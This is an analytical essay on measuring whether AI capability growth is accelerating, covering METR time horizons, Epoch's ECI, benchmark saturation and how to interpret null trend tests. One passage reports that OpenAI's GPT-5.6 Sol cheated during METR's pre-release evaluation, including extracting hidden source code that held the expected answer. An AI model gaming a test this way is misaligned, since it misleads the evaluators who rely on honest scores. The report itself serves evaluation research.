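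A hyperbola can appear to fit time horizons better than an exponential because the comparison is unfair. Least squares on minutes gives most of the weight to the latest models, because a 10% error is 24 minutes on a four-hour horizon but 24 seconds on a four-minute one. Least squares on log minutes weights the two errors equally. An analyst who fits a hyperbola to minutes and an exponential to log minutes, then compares their errors in minutes, gives the hyperbola an advantage. A fair comparison fits and scores both curves on the same scale.

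*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses Akaike weights, which turn AIC scores into shares that add up to 1, to compare exponential and hyperbolic curves. The two nearly tie on METR's 50% horizon, with 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. The hyperbola gets 0.99 on a different measure that the author introduces, the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as METR's human testers.

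The second result follows largely from the definition. Success falls with task length for both people and AI systems, and the new horizon is the length at which the two fitted curves cross. Its logarithm is a fraction:

log horizon = (gap between the intercepts) / (gap between the slopes)

AI systems already do better than people on short tasks, which gives them the better intercept, but people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The log of the horizon is the intercept gap divided by the slope gap, so it goes to infinity as the slope gap closes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 440 minutes on this measure. Halving its slope gap while leaving the intercepts alone would square the horizon in minutes, giving 193,600 minutes, or 134 days of continuous work. Steady improvement in the slope is therefore enough to make the log of the horizon follow a hyperbola, without any acceleration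 in research.

Opus 4.5 shows how unstable the measure becomes. Its slope nearly matched the human one (−0.40 against −0.38), which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes. If people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% in METR's fitted curve, the horizon would fall to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The higher success rate is plausible because METR has said that its human testers lacked strong incentives on long tasks. The author cautions against reading much into the 444 billion figure and says that the weights are sensitive to which models the fit includes.

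### An S-curve and the models released after it

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data are just as compatible with a coming plateau. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons, in minutes, of 15 leading models and found that its midpoint was 6 June 2025. An S-curve rises fastest at its midpoint, so this fit implies that the fastest growth in minutes is already over.

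Their S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted it to minutes, while METR fitted its curve to log minutes, so the comparison has the same flaw as the one between a hyperbola and an exponential. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, without offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

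Later models can still test the curve's prediction. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the best horizons around June 2025, the curve's midpoint, were roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling should be about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes that November, before the paper came out, but its interval began at 109 minutes, below the predicted ceiling. Opus 4.6 is a stronger test. Its estimate is 12 hours, and Timothy Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end, 300 minutes, is well above the ceiling.

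The paper's second model holds up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time because a new component takes over as an old one levels off. In a simplified version, the authors prove that growth continues until the last component passes its midpoint and then stops. Further progress would then require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

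That model stays close to METR's original projection until about July 2026 and then flattens. The original projection, with a doubling time of seven months, implies a horizon of roughly five or six hours by July. Opus 4.6's central estimate was twice that in February, although the lower end of its interval is five hours. The ECI also showed no plateau by September 2026, since Astra was on the trend line. Two or three months of data are too few to reject a plateau that begins gradually, but so far there is no evidence for one. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a conference version of the argument, has a firmer title but still depends on the claim that the midpoint has passed.

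### When the tasks are too short to show a bend

METR's version 1.1 suite has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and then doubled every four months, it would be about 57 hours by November. If it doubled every two months instead, it would be about 270 hours. Both values are beyond the longest task, so researchers could not use the suite to directly distinguish a steady trend from one twice as fast.

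METR's logistic formula still produces a number in this range by extrapolation. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 is shallow, with a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. With that slope, a model with a 32-hour horizon should succeed on 60% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon on 69%. If the suite had 20 tasks of that length, chance differences in which tasks were included could easily move the success rate by 9 percentage points, enough to hide a full doubling of the horizon.

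The estimate also depends on results far from the 50% point. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure by removing a penalty that had made every success curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the horizon. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones, which means the error had added a slight false upward bend to the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, too little to explain all of the acceleration since 2024.

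Other reasonable choices make more difference than the correction did. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 show the range.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| The same, with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
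| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better results on short tasks lower the horizon, which seems paradoxical. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, a logistic curve can fit those failures only by being shallower throughout, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

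The adjustment in the third and fifth rows addresses a subtler bias. Some human times are averages of a few attempts, and others are researchers' estimates. METR expects about 80% of the estimates to be within a factor of 4 of the true time. According to the statistician who replied to the Bayesian reanalysis, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of models that solve them. METR finds that this bias made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5.

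Because these biases mainly affect the newest models, they can look like acceleration. On the standard method, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, or 1.3 doublings in ten weeks. With the table's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, 320 minutes, the gain is only an eighth of a doubling. That comparison is unfavorable to Opus 4.6 because it adjusts only that model's horizon, and METR stresses that the noise adjustment is very uncertain. Still, the same test results can support either a large jump or hardly any progress.

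Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol harder to measure. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the detected cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes.

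The highest of these values is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is 13 to 20 months of progress at METR's doubling times of 89 and 131 days. Against the trend, the lowest value would suggest that progress had stalled since February, and the highest would suggest a sharp acceleration. A standard rule for handling cheating would make the series consistent, but the long tasks would still be missing.

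METR has begun to rely on other evidence. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A few demanding tasks can help show whether a model speeds up AI research, but they can't extend a trend measured on 230 others. The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues offer a better way to look for a recent bend in the trend, provided METR also runs enough older models on them. If METR runs only the newest models on the new tasks, a change in slope where the new results begin could come from the change in tasks.

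## Check how much of capability the series covers

Longer tasks let METR's suite measure more capable models, but they don't change its subject matter, which METR describes as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An upward bend in that series shows that progress sped up on this kind of work. Forecasters usually want to know about capability in general. A narrow series can miss acceleration in areas it doesn't test, or make a local speed-up look general if developers shift their efforts toward the areas it does test.

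### What a single benchmark measures

A benchmark samples one kind of task, and rates of progress differ widely between kinds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields. The horizon doubled about every 3 months for mathematics contest questions and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but grew at a similar rate. The estimates are rough, because for some benchmarks METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls with task length. Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every field examined. However, METR notes that these fields leave out most of the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in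 the United States.

Each benchmark also measures improvement only within a limited range of difficulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the best models are level but far from that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and scores may spread out again when a new kind of model arrives. By this definition, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed more of it.

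The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise in a score. They replace the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, their saturation index is 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they class as high. With the full 400 questions in the noise formula, the index falls to 0.05, which they class as low. They report that this change moves more than four-fifths of the benchmarks into a different class but largely preserves their order. The link between age and saturation is therefore more secure than the count.

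Developers often train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. They therefore suit reinforcement learning, even when no test questions leak. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a competition based on abstract puzzles, argues that reasoning systems can reliably automate a field if their training data cover the necessary knowledge and the tasks give a verifiable signal of success. Most benchmarks provide such a signal by design. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent training on similar ones. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference to saturation, although only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private.

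### How a series can miss a bend or exaggerate one

Cybersecurity is a recent example of progress that a general index could miss. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software weakness. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a jump confined to this field would barely have moved it.

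Benchmark ceilings hid the jump even within cybersecurity. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked about equal. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder benchmarks then showed a large gap. This was a jump by one model, not a lasting change of slope, but a change of slope would be just as hard to see on saturated benchmarks.

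Shifting effort toward the tested domains can exaggerate an upward bend in a benchmark series. Suppose ten domains each improve by 10 points a year, and benchmarks cover only two of them. Developers then move staff and computing power into those two, which start to improve by 20 points a year, while the other eight slow to 7.5. The slope of the benchmark series doubles, but the average over all ten domains still rises by 10 points a year. In practice, total research effort isn't fixed and skills partly carry over between domains, so the other eight may not slow down, and the benchmarks alone can't show whether they do.

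### Epoch's comparison of four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the broadest published check on whether acceleration appears in more than one measure. It covers two existing series and two new indices. Epoch built the new indices from results on individual questions or attempts, using the same kind of logistic model as the ECI.

| Measure | Contents | End of the first training window | Result |
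|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the series back to March 2022 | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| METR time horizon | Logarithm of the 50% horizon, version 1.1 | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | School competition problems, FrontierMath and results from MathArena | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No acceleration |

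Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each series: a straight line, a quadratic, a hyperbola, a power law, an exponential, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, and a line with an added logarithmic term, which bends very gently. Epoch ranked the curves by the accuracy of their expanding-window forecasts over six months. The separate lines performed best across the three accelerating measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch says it can't give a precise growth rate.

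The success of the two lines is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the acceleration. Epoch chose this split after it knew how important reasoning models had become, and a forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit. The label "reasoning model" also combines several changes that arrived within a few months of one another: developers used more reinforcement learning after pre-training, let models use more computing power per answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

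### Why WeirdML V2 did not bend

A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML V2. According to *WeirdML Benchmark*, a model must write working code that learns from an unfamiliar dataset, with limited computing power and time, and may revise its code over five rounds. Epoch suggests that these restrictions explain why the trend doesn't bend. The model can't use outside tools or experiment freely, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

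A later experiment partly tests this explanation. *Agentic WeirdML* gave two models the same 17 tasks but let them explore the training data and test their code before submitting it. They still had at most five scored submissions.

| Model | Standard test | With free exploration | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% | 4 |

The last column converts the gains using Epoch's slope of 0.08 for WeirdML. At 14 points a year, they correspond to about nine months of progress for Opus 4.7 and three for GPT-5.5. The standard test therefore fails to measure some of what current models can do. This would explain the missing bend only if older models gained less from the same freedom, and the experiment included no older models. The freer version is also close to its ceiling. The best scores on each task by any model average 92.3%, which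 leaves about 4 points of room.

Epoch's other explanation is low power, because the WeirdML V2 series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Suppose a series has six records a year, a scatter of 3 points, and a year and a half of data after a known break, where the slope rises by 8 points a year. That rise is roughly the difference in slope between Epoch's ECI lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. With one year of data before the break, the slope-change formula gives a 42% chance of detecting the change, so WeirdML V2 could easily have missed a bend as large as the one in the ECI. With two and a half years before the break, about what the ECI has, the chance is 93%.

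WeirdML V2 uses the same tasks throughout, so its trend can't have a false kink where easier tests join harder ones, as the trends in the ECI and METR's suite may.

Each explanation suggests a different check. Running old models with free exploration would test the effect of the restrictions. A confidence interval for the change of slope would show how large a bend could have gone undetected, and other long series from single benchmarks would test the effect of the join. Until someone runs these checks, the WeirdML result is only weak evidence that progress in machine-learning skills stayed steady.

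Epoch cautions against generalising from the three measures that accelerated. Those measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check, such as management.

### Whether combining benchmarks helps

An index built from many benchmarks covers more than any one of them, and there is good evidence that most benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores, gives similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across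 ten benchmarks and 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the leading factor accounts for 74.5% of the variance shared by twelve benchmarks across 96 model configurations. Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Part of this pattern reflects time. Newer AI models tend to be better at almost everything, so their abilities are correlated, just as height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the leading factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be large or negligible.

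A common factor justifies ranking models on one scale, but it does not show that the domains accelerated together. If every new model beats its predecessor at both mathematics and essay writing, the rank correlation between the two domains is 1, even if the rate of progress in mathematics triples and the rate in writing stays constant.

Some evidence also suggests that capability has more than one dimension. Zhu used scores on the other benchmarks to predict scores on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. A simple average explained 77% of the variance, and a representation with three factors explained 81%. The three-factor advantage held for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

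In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. General capability accounted for about half the variance. A second, smaller component, which he called "Claudiness", separated out models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This component was only borderline significant, and Burnham had filled in missing scores from similar models, which can affect the results. Newer data partly support the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the advantage in software engineering had persisted across most generations, while the weakness in mathematics might be shrinking.

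Burnham describes two possible reasons for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work to improve them all. The correlations would be similar in both worlds, but a bend in mathematics scores would imply a bend elsewhere only in the deep world. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

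Agreement between indices is also weaker evidence if they share benchmarks. Epoch's mathematics index and the ECI both use FrontierMath and a mock version of a school mathematics competition, and the three measures that accelerated in Epoch's comparison cover many of the same models. If the errors in three estimates of a change in slope have a correlation of 0.7, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging 1.25 independent estimates would. The three positive results therefore shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

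The choice of benchmarks affects an index too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight in their fit without adding any data. They acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

### How an average dilutes a bend

Suppose an index is the plain average of ten domains that each rise by 10 points a year. One domain then triples its pace to 30. The index now rises by

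(9 × 10 + 30) / 10 = 12 points a year.

If progress in one of the ten domains becomes three times as fast, the index speeds up by only 20%, to 12 points a year. A change of that size would probably not be detectable in the published ECI records since late 2024. The index would also rise by 12 points a year if all ten domains sped up by a fifth, so even a precise measurement of its slope couldn't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters to a forecaster if the domain that sped up threefold is AI research.

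Averaging reduces noise, but not enough to offset the dilution. If the errors in the ten domains are independent, the average has about a third of the noise of one domain but only a tenth of the affected domain's change in slope. With a long record before the break, the acceleration then takes about 2.2 times as long to detect in the index as in a series for the affected domain alone. If the domains share all their errors, averaging removes no noise, and detection takes 4.6 times as long. The average works better when every domain speeds up by a similar amount and their errors are at least partly independent.

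Unequal weights can exaggerate a bend instead. If the accelerating domain makes up 10% of the work a forecaster cares about but 40% of the index, the index rises by 18 points a year, while a properly weighted average would rise by 12.

### Testing domain by domain

Fitting a separate series for each domain avoids dilution. Epoch publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but warns against using them to compare long-term trends. It takes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from a wider fit, and fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on every version at their values on the general index. Every domain therefore gains 20 points between those two models, however fast it improved. These versions can still reveal a one-off jump, like the one in cybersecurity. To test for a lasting bend, the analyst should re-estimate the benchmarks' difficulties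 and slopes from each domain's own results, as Epoch did for its mathematics index, and then compare the late slope of each domain's trend with its early slope.

The analyst should then freeze the set of benchmarks and their weights, because the public ECI changes too often for a trend test. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks fed into the index. Adding harder tests is sensible for ranking current models. To test a trend, the analyst can publish a frozen series beside the updated one. A bend that appears only in the updated series may be an effect of the new tests.

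At least one domain should consist of tasks that a computer can't easily mark, such as advising a client or planning a project. These need human judges, whose standards may drift over time. To guard against this, the judges can mark old and new models' answers together, without knowing which model wrote which. Such tests cost more and produce noisier scores, so the analyst should calculate their statistical power before relying on a null result.

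Real-world outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but interpreting them requires a record of the effort behind them. After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious software vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may reflect spending rather than greater capability, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding such flaws, and Epoch notes that earlier models might have found many of them with the same spending. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Vulnerabilities found per dollar would be more informative than the raw count, provided the analyst also accounts for how thoroughly people had already searched the code.

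Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false bend. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten domains is tested at the 0.5% level, and its bend must exceed about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. This raises the smallest bend that a test can detect 80% of the time by about 30%. That loss of sensitivity is modest compared with averaging the domains, which shrinks a bend in only one of them tenfold. Because domains share models and some measurement errors, the correction is usually stricter than necessary. Using a simulated threshold for the largest of the ten bends avoids this. A forecaster who expects acceleration in one particular domain can name it beforehand and test it at the ordinary 5% level, treating any bends in the other nine as leads to test on later data.

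## Interpret a null result

When a test finds no bend, people tend to conclude that the test detected no bend, that any bend is smaller than some stated size, or that no bend is coming. They often confuse these three conclusions, although each needs different evidence.

### Three conclusions from one test

In the test on the 15 record ECI scores up to September 2026, the slope after October 2025 was 1.2 times the slope before it, with a 90% interval from 0.9 to 1.5.

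| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Do the ECI records support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test detected no bend | A test with rules set beforehand that fails to prefer a bent curve | Yes, for a change of slope in October 2025 |
| Any bend is smaller than a stated size | An interval that lies wholly below that size | Yes for a doubling, no for a rise of a quarter |
| No bend is coming | Evidence that the causes of a bend are absent, too weak or about to meet an obstacle | No |

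With few enough data, an analyst will nearly always fail to detect a bend, so a null result alone doesn't show that any bend is small. Showing that requires an equivalence test. A straight line up to today also can't establish that no bend is coming, because the data would look the same if a bend started tomorrow. Anyone making that forecast has to argue from causes, for example by showing that ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort.

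Arguments from causes can also go wrong. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If growth rose from 4.5-fold to 20-fold a year and stayed there, it would remain finite, but the log-scale trend would bend sharply upward. In a series of posts on the idea of a technological singularity, Princeton CITP overlooks this possibility. It argues that the growth rate of machine intelligence can't literally become infinite, treats this as ruling out faster-than-exponential growth, and takes steady exponential growth as the obvious alternative. CITP is right that exponential growth need not mean an explosion, since a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially. But that account takes about 70 years to double, while frontier training compute takes about five months.

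Evidence about causes can also be too weak to reveal a speed-up, and then failing to find one can't show that there isn't one. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and question design, and because people rarely give calibrated answers to such questions.

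The same caution applies to alarming conclusions. In November, METR reported that it had seen no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, which is a null result from a search for obstacles. According to thezvi, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information and was not confident in its latest view.

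### How much a null should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a regime that should already have bent the series, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the regime is real, the test misses it with probability 1 − power. If it isn't, the test gives a null 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

belief after a null = 0.3(1 − power) / [0.3(1 − power) + 0.7 × 0.95]

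| Power | Belief after a null | Belief after a detected bend |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 81% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 87% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 89% |

With 20% power, a null result barely changes the forecaster's probability of the regime, while a detected bend doubles it, because noise rarely triggers the test. In the 50-model compute series, a null result would lower the probability of a doubled slope from 30% to 1% if the change was due at mid-period, but only to 22% if it was due a year before the end.

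The test has more power to detect large bends than small ones, so a null result also changes which bends the forecaster should expect. Suppose the 30% consists of 10% for a doubling, which the test would detect 90% of the time, and 20% for a gentle rise, which it would detect 20% of the time. After a null result, the probability of a doubling falls to about 1%, but that of a gentle rise falls only to 19%. A forecaster who reports just the total, now 20%, hides the fact that almost all of the drop came from the doubling.

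Several null results in a row can be stronger evidence against upward curvature than one, but weaker than they seem. Five independent tests with 20% power would lower a 30% belief in upward curvature to about 15%. Five monthly tests on the same ECI series share nearly all their records, so together they provide little more evidence than the last one alone.

### Regimes that have not started yet

This calculation applies only to a regime that should already have begun. Consider a forecast that the rate of progress will double once an AI system can complete half of a fixed set of month-long research tasks. If no system can do that yet, the forecast and the steady-growth view both predict a straight line so far. A null result is then equally likely under both, so the forecaster stays at 30% however powerful the test is.

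The August 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project shows how a null result can be expected even when a regime is under way. The forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The table extends that trend a year in each direction and converts uplift into overall progress using the exponents implied by Anthropic's and Greenblatt's estimates, 0.19 and 0.40.

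| Date | Coding uplift | Overall speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.2 | 1.03 to 1.07 |
| August 2026 | 2.0 | 1.14 to 1.32 |
| August 2027 | 6.3 | 1.4 to 2.1 |

Coding is only part of research, so these speed-ups are probably too high. Even with them, AI would have raised the overall pace by only 10 to 23% in the year to August 2026. The ECI test needed a rise of nearly 50% to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Someone who held this forecast should therefore have expected the null result in the public records, and had no reason to abandon the forecast because of it.

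Critics can reply that this defence is always available, and that no result can count against the claim if the forecaster moves the start date after every null. An honest forecaster would instead lower the probability each time. Suppose the 30% consists of 10% each for a start in 2026, 2027 and 2028, and a highly reliable test at the end of each year finds nothing. The total should fall to 22% after the first null, 13% after the second and zero after the third, so a forecaster who stays at 30% has added later dates without saying so.

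Moving a date is legitimate when the forecaster has learned something about the timing. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their date for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s because progress seemed somewhat slower than in their scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which followed a report in The Guardian. Their later updates moved the date earlier again, and the AI Futures Project subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Dates that move both ways with the evidence are a good sign, but the group's forecasts would be easier to judge if it said in advance which results would move them, and how far.

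Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks for something similar. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but calls for a more precise definition and for intermediate predictions covering the period before powerful AI arrives. It then tries to state the prediction in a form that events could prove false, and describes what progress up to 2027 would need to look like. Intermediate predictions are the best protection against forecasters endlessly postponing the start of the bend. A forecaster who expects a bend in 2028 could predict how many month-long tasks AI systems will complete by the end of 2027, and would lose credibility if they completed almost none.

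### Hyperbolic growth far from its end date

Self-amplifying growth can also look straight on a log scale for years. In the gentler of the two hyperbolic curves described earlier, which follows from the feedback equation, the log-scale slope is inversely proportional to the time left before the formula becomes infinite. When that time is long, six years shorten it by only a small fraction, so the slope hardly changes.

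The table shows a quantity over two different six-year periods, in each of which it initially grows 4.5-fold a year. The power figures are for a test of the quadratic term on 50 evenly spaced models, with independent errors and the same scatter as in the compute example.

| Period before divergence | Growth at the end | Slope ratio, end to start | Power | 30% belief after a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
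| 30 to 24 years | 6.6-fold a year | 1.25 | 8% | 29% |
| 10 to 4 years | 43-fold a year | 2.5 | 79% | 9% |

Thirty years before divergence, the test is only slightly more likely to find a bend than it would be on a straight series. The two rows correspond to λ exceeding β by about 0.02 and 0.07 in the feedback equation. Nobody can estimate the exponents λ and β precisely enough to tell which row applies.

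A null result can still set a lower limit on the time remaining before divergence. If growth has followed this curve throughout a six-year series, and the slope at the end is at most r times the slope at the start, at least 6/(r − 1) years remain. That is at least six years if r is 2, and at least 24 years if r is 1.25. This lower limit doesn't account for feedback that begins later or grows stronger, so a forecaster who expects both automation and compute to change a great deal in the next few years can't rely on it for long.

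### A straight line from offsetting causes

A trend line can also stay straight when two causes offset each other. In the feedback equation, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, research effort must grow 1.59-fold a year to keep software doubling annually, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose growth in human effort slows to 1.2-fold a year, and AI assistance supplies the missing factor of 1.32. The line stays straight, although AI now provides about 60% of the growth in effort, measured on a log scale. Without AI, software growth would gradually fall from 2-fold to about 1.3-fold a year. To judge AI's contribution, the analyst therefore needs to compare the observed slope with an estimate of what it would have been without AI, rather than with the old slope.

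Slower growth in compute can produce the same effect. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a capability index.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 5-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Points gained from compute | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Points gained from better methods | 8 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Total gain | 15 | 15 | 15 |

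Progress in methods speeds up by more than half, but a test on the index gives a null result. The next three years could look very different. A shrinking gain from compute can offset faster progress in methods only until that gain reaches zero, and it can't fall further unless developers start using less compute. If progress in methods kept speeding up, the index would soon bend upward.

The effect of AI assistance at its early 2026 level would be easy to miss. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI's speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 1.4 at the start of the year to about 1.6. With the same two exponents, that increase would raise the overall pace by only 3 to 5%. A small slowdown elsewhere would cancel this gain, and even without one, no published test could detect it.

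Measurement errors can also hide a bend. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, repeats a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Suppose a horizon that used to double twice a year begins to double three times a year, growing 8-fold. If METR underestimates the lengths of the new, longer tasks by half, it will measure 4-fold growth, or two doublings, and the trend will look unchanged.

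The relation between capability and research speed may not be constant either. The same METR author points out that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI system that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work. Even if the time horizon follows a straight line, AI's contribution to research could therefore grow slowly for a while and quickly later.

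Totals need a different check, for whether the mix of companies has changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026 to date. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so Anthropic's rising share would have sped up the total's growth even if neither company's own growth rate had increased.

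As with pre-training and post-training compute, a total bends upward on a log scale if its parts grow steadily but at different rates. If the parts grow at different rates and the total is still straight, at least one part must be slowing down. An analyst who finds a straight line in total industry compute, revenue or research spending should therefore look at the parts before concluding that nothing has changed.

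METR's investigation at Anthropic shows which inputs to examine. According to thezvi, it covered past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute by domain, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 staff interviews. METR needed these data to explain a bend, but they would also show whether a straight line concealed one. Outsiders have far less data. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-training has improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and lower is better. Publishing it alongside training compute would help to separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger runs, although it leaves out gains from post-training.

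### What people concluded from the 2026 trends

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of forecasts of rapid AI progress, draws sceptical conclusions from the trends. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he praised METR's care over its tasks but objected to measuring AI systems by human completion time and 50% success. According to a summary by Clawdbytes (2026), he argued against panic over Claude Mythos in May 2026 on the grounds that the model was on trend on the ECI, that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the model's gains came largely from symbolic tools (conventional software that works alongside the language model), and that exponential curves always plateau.

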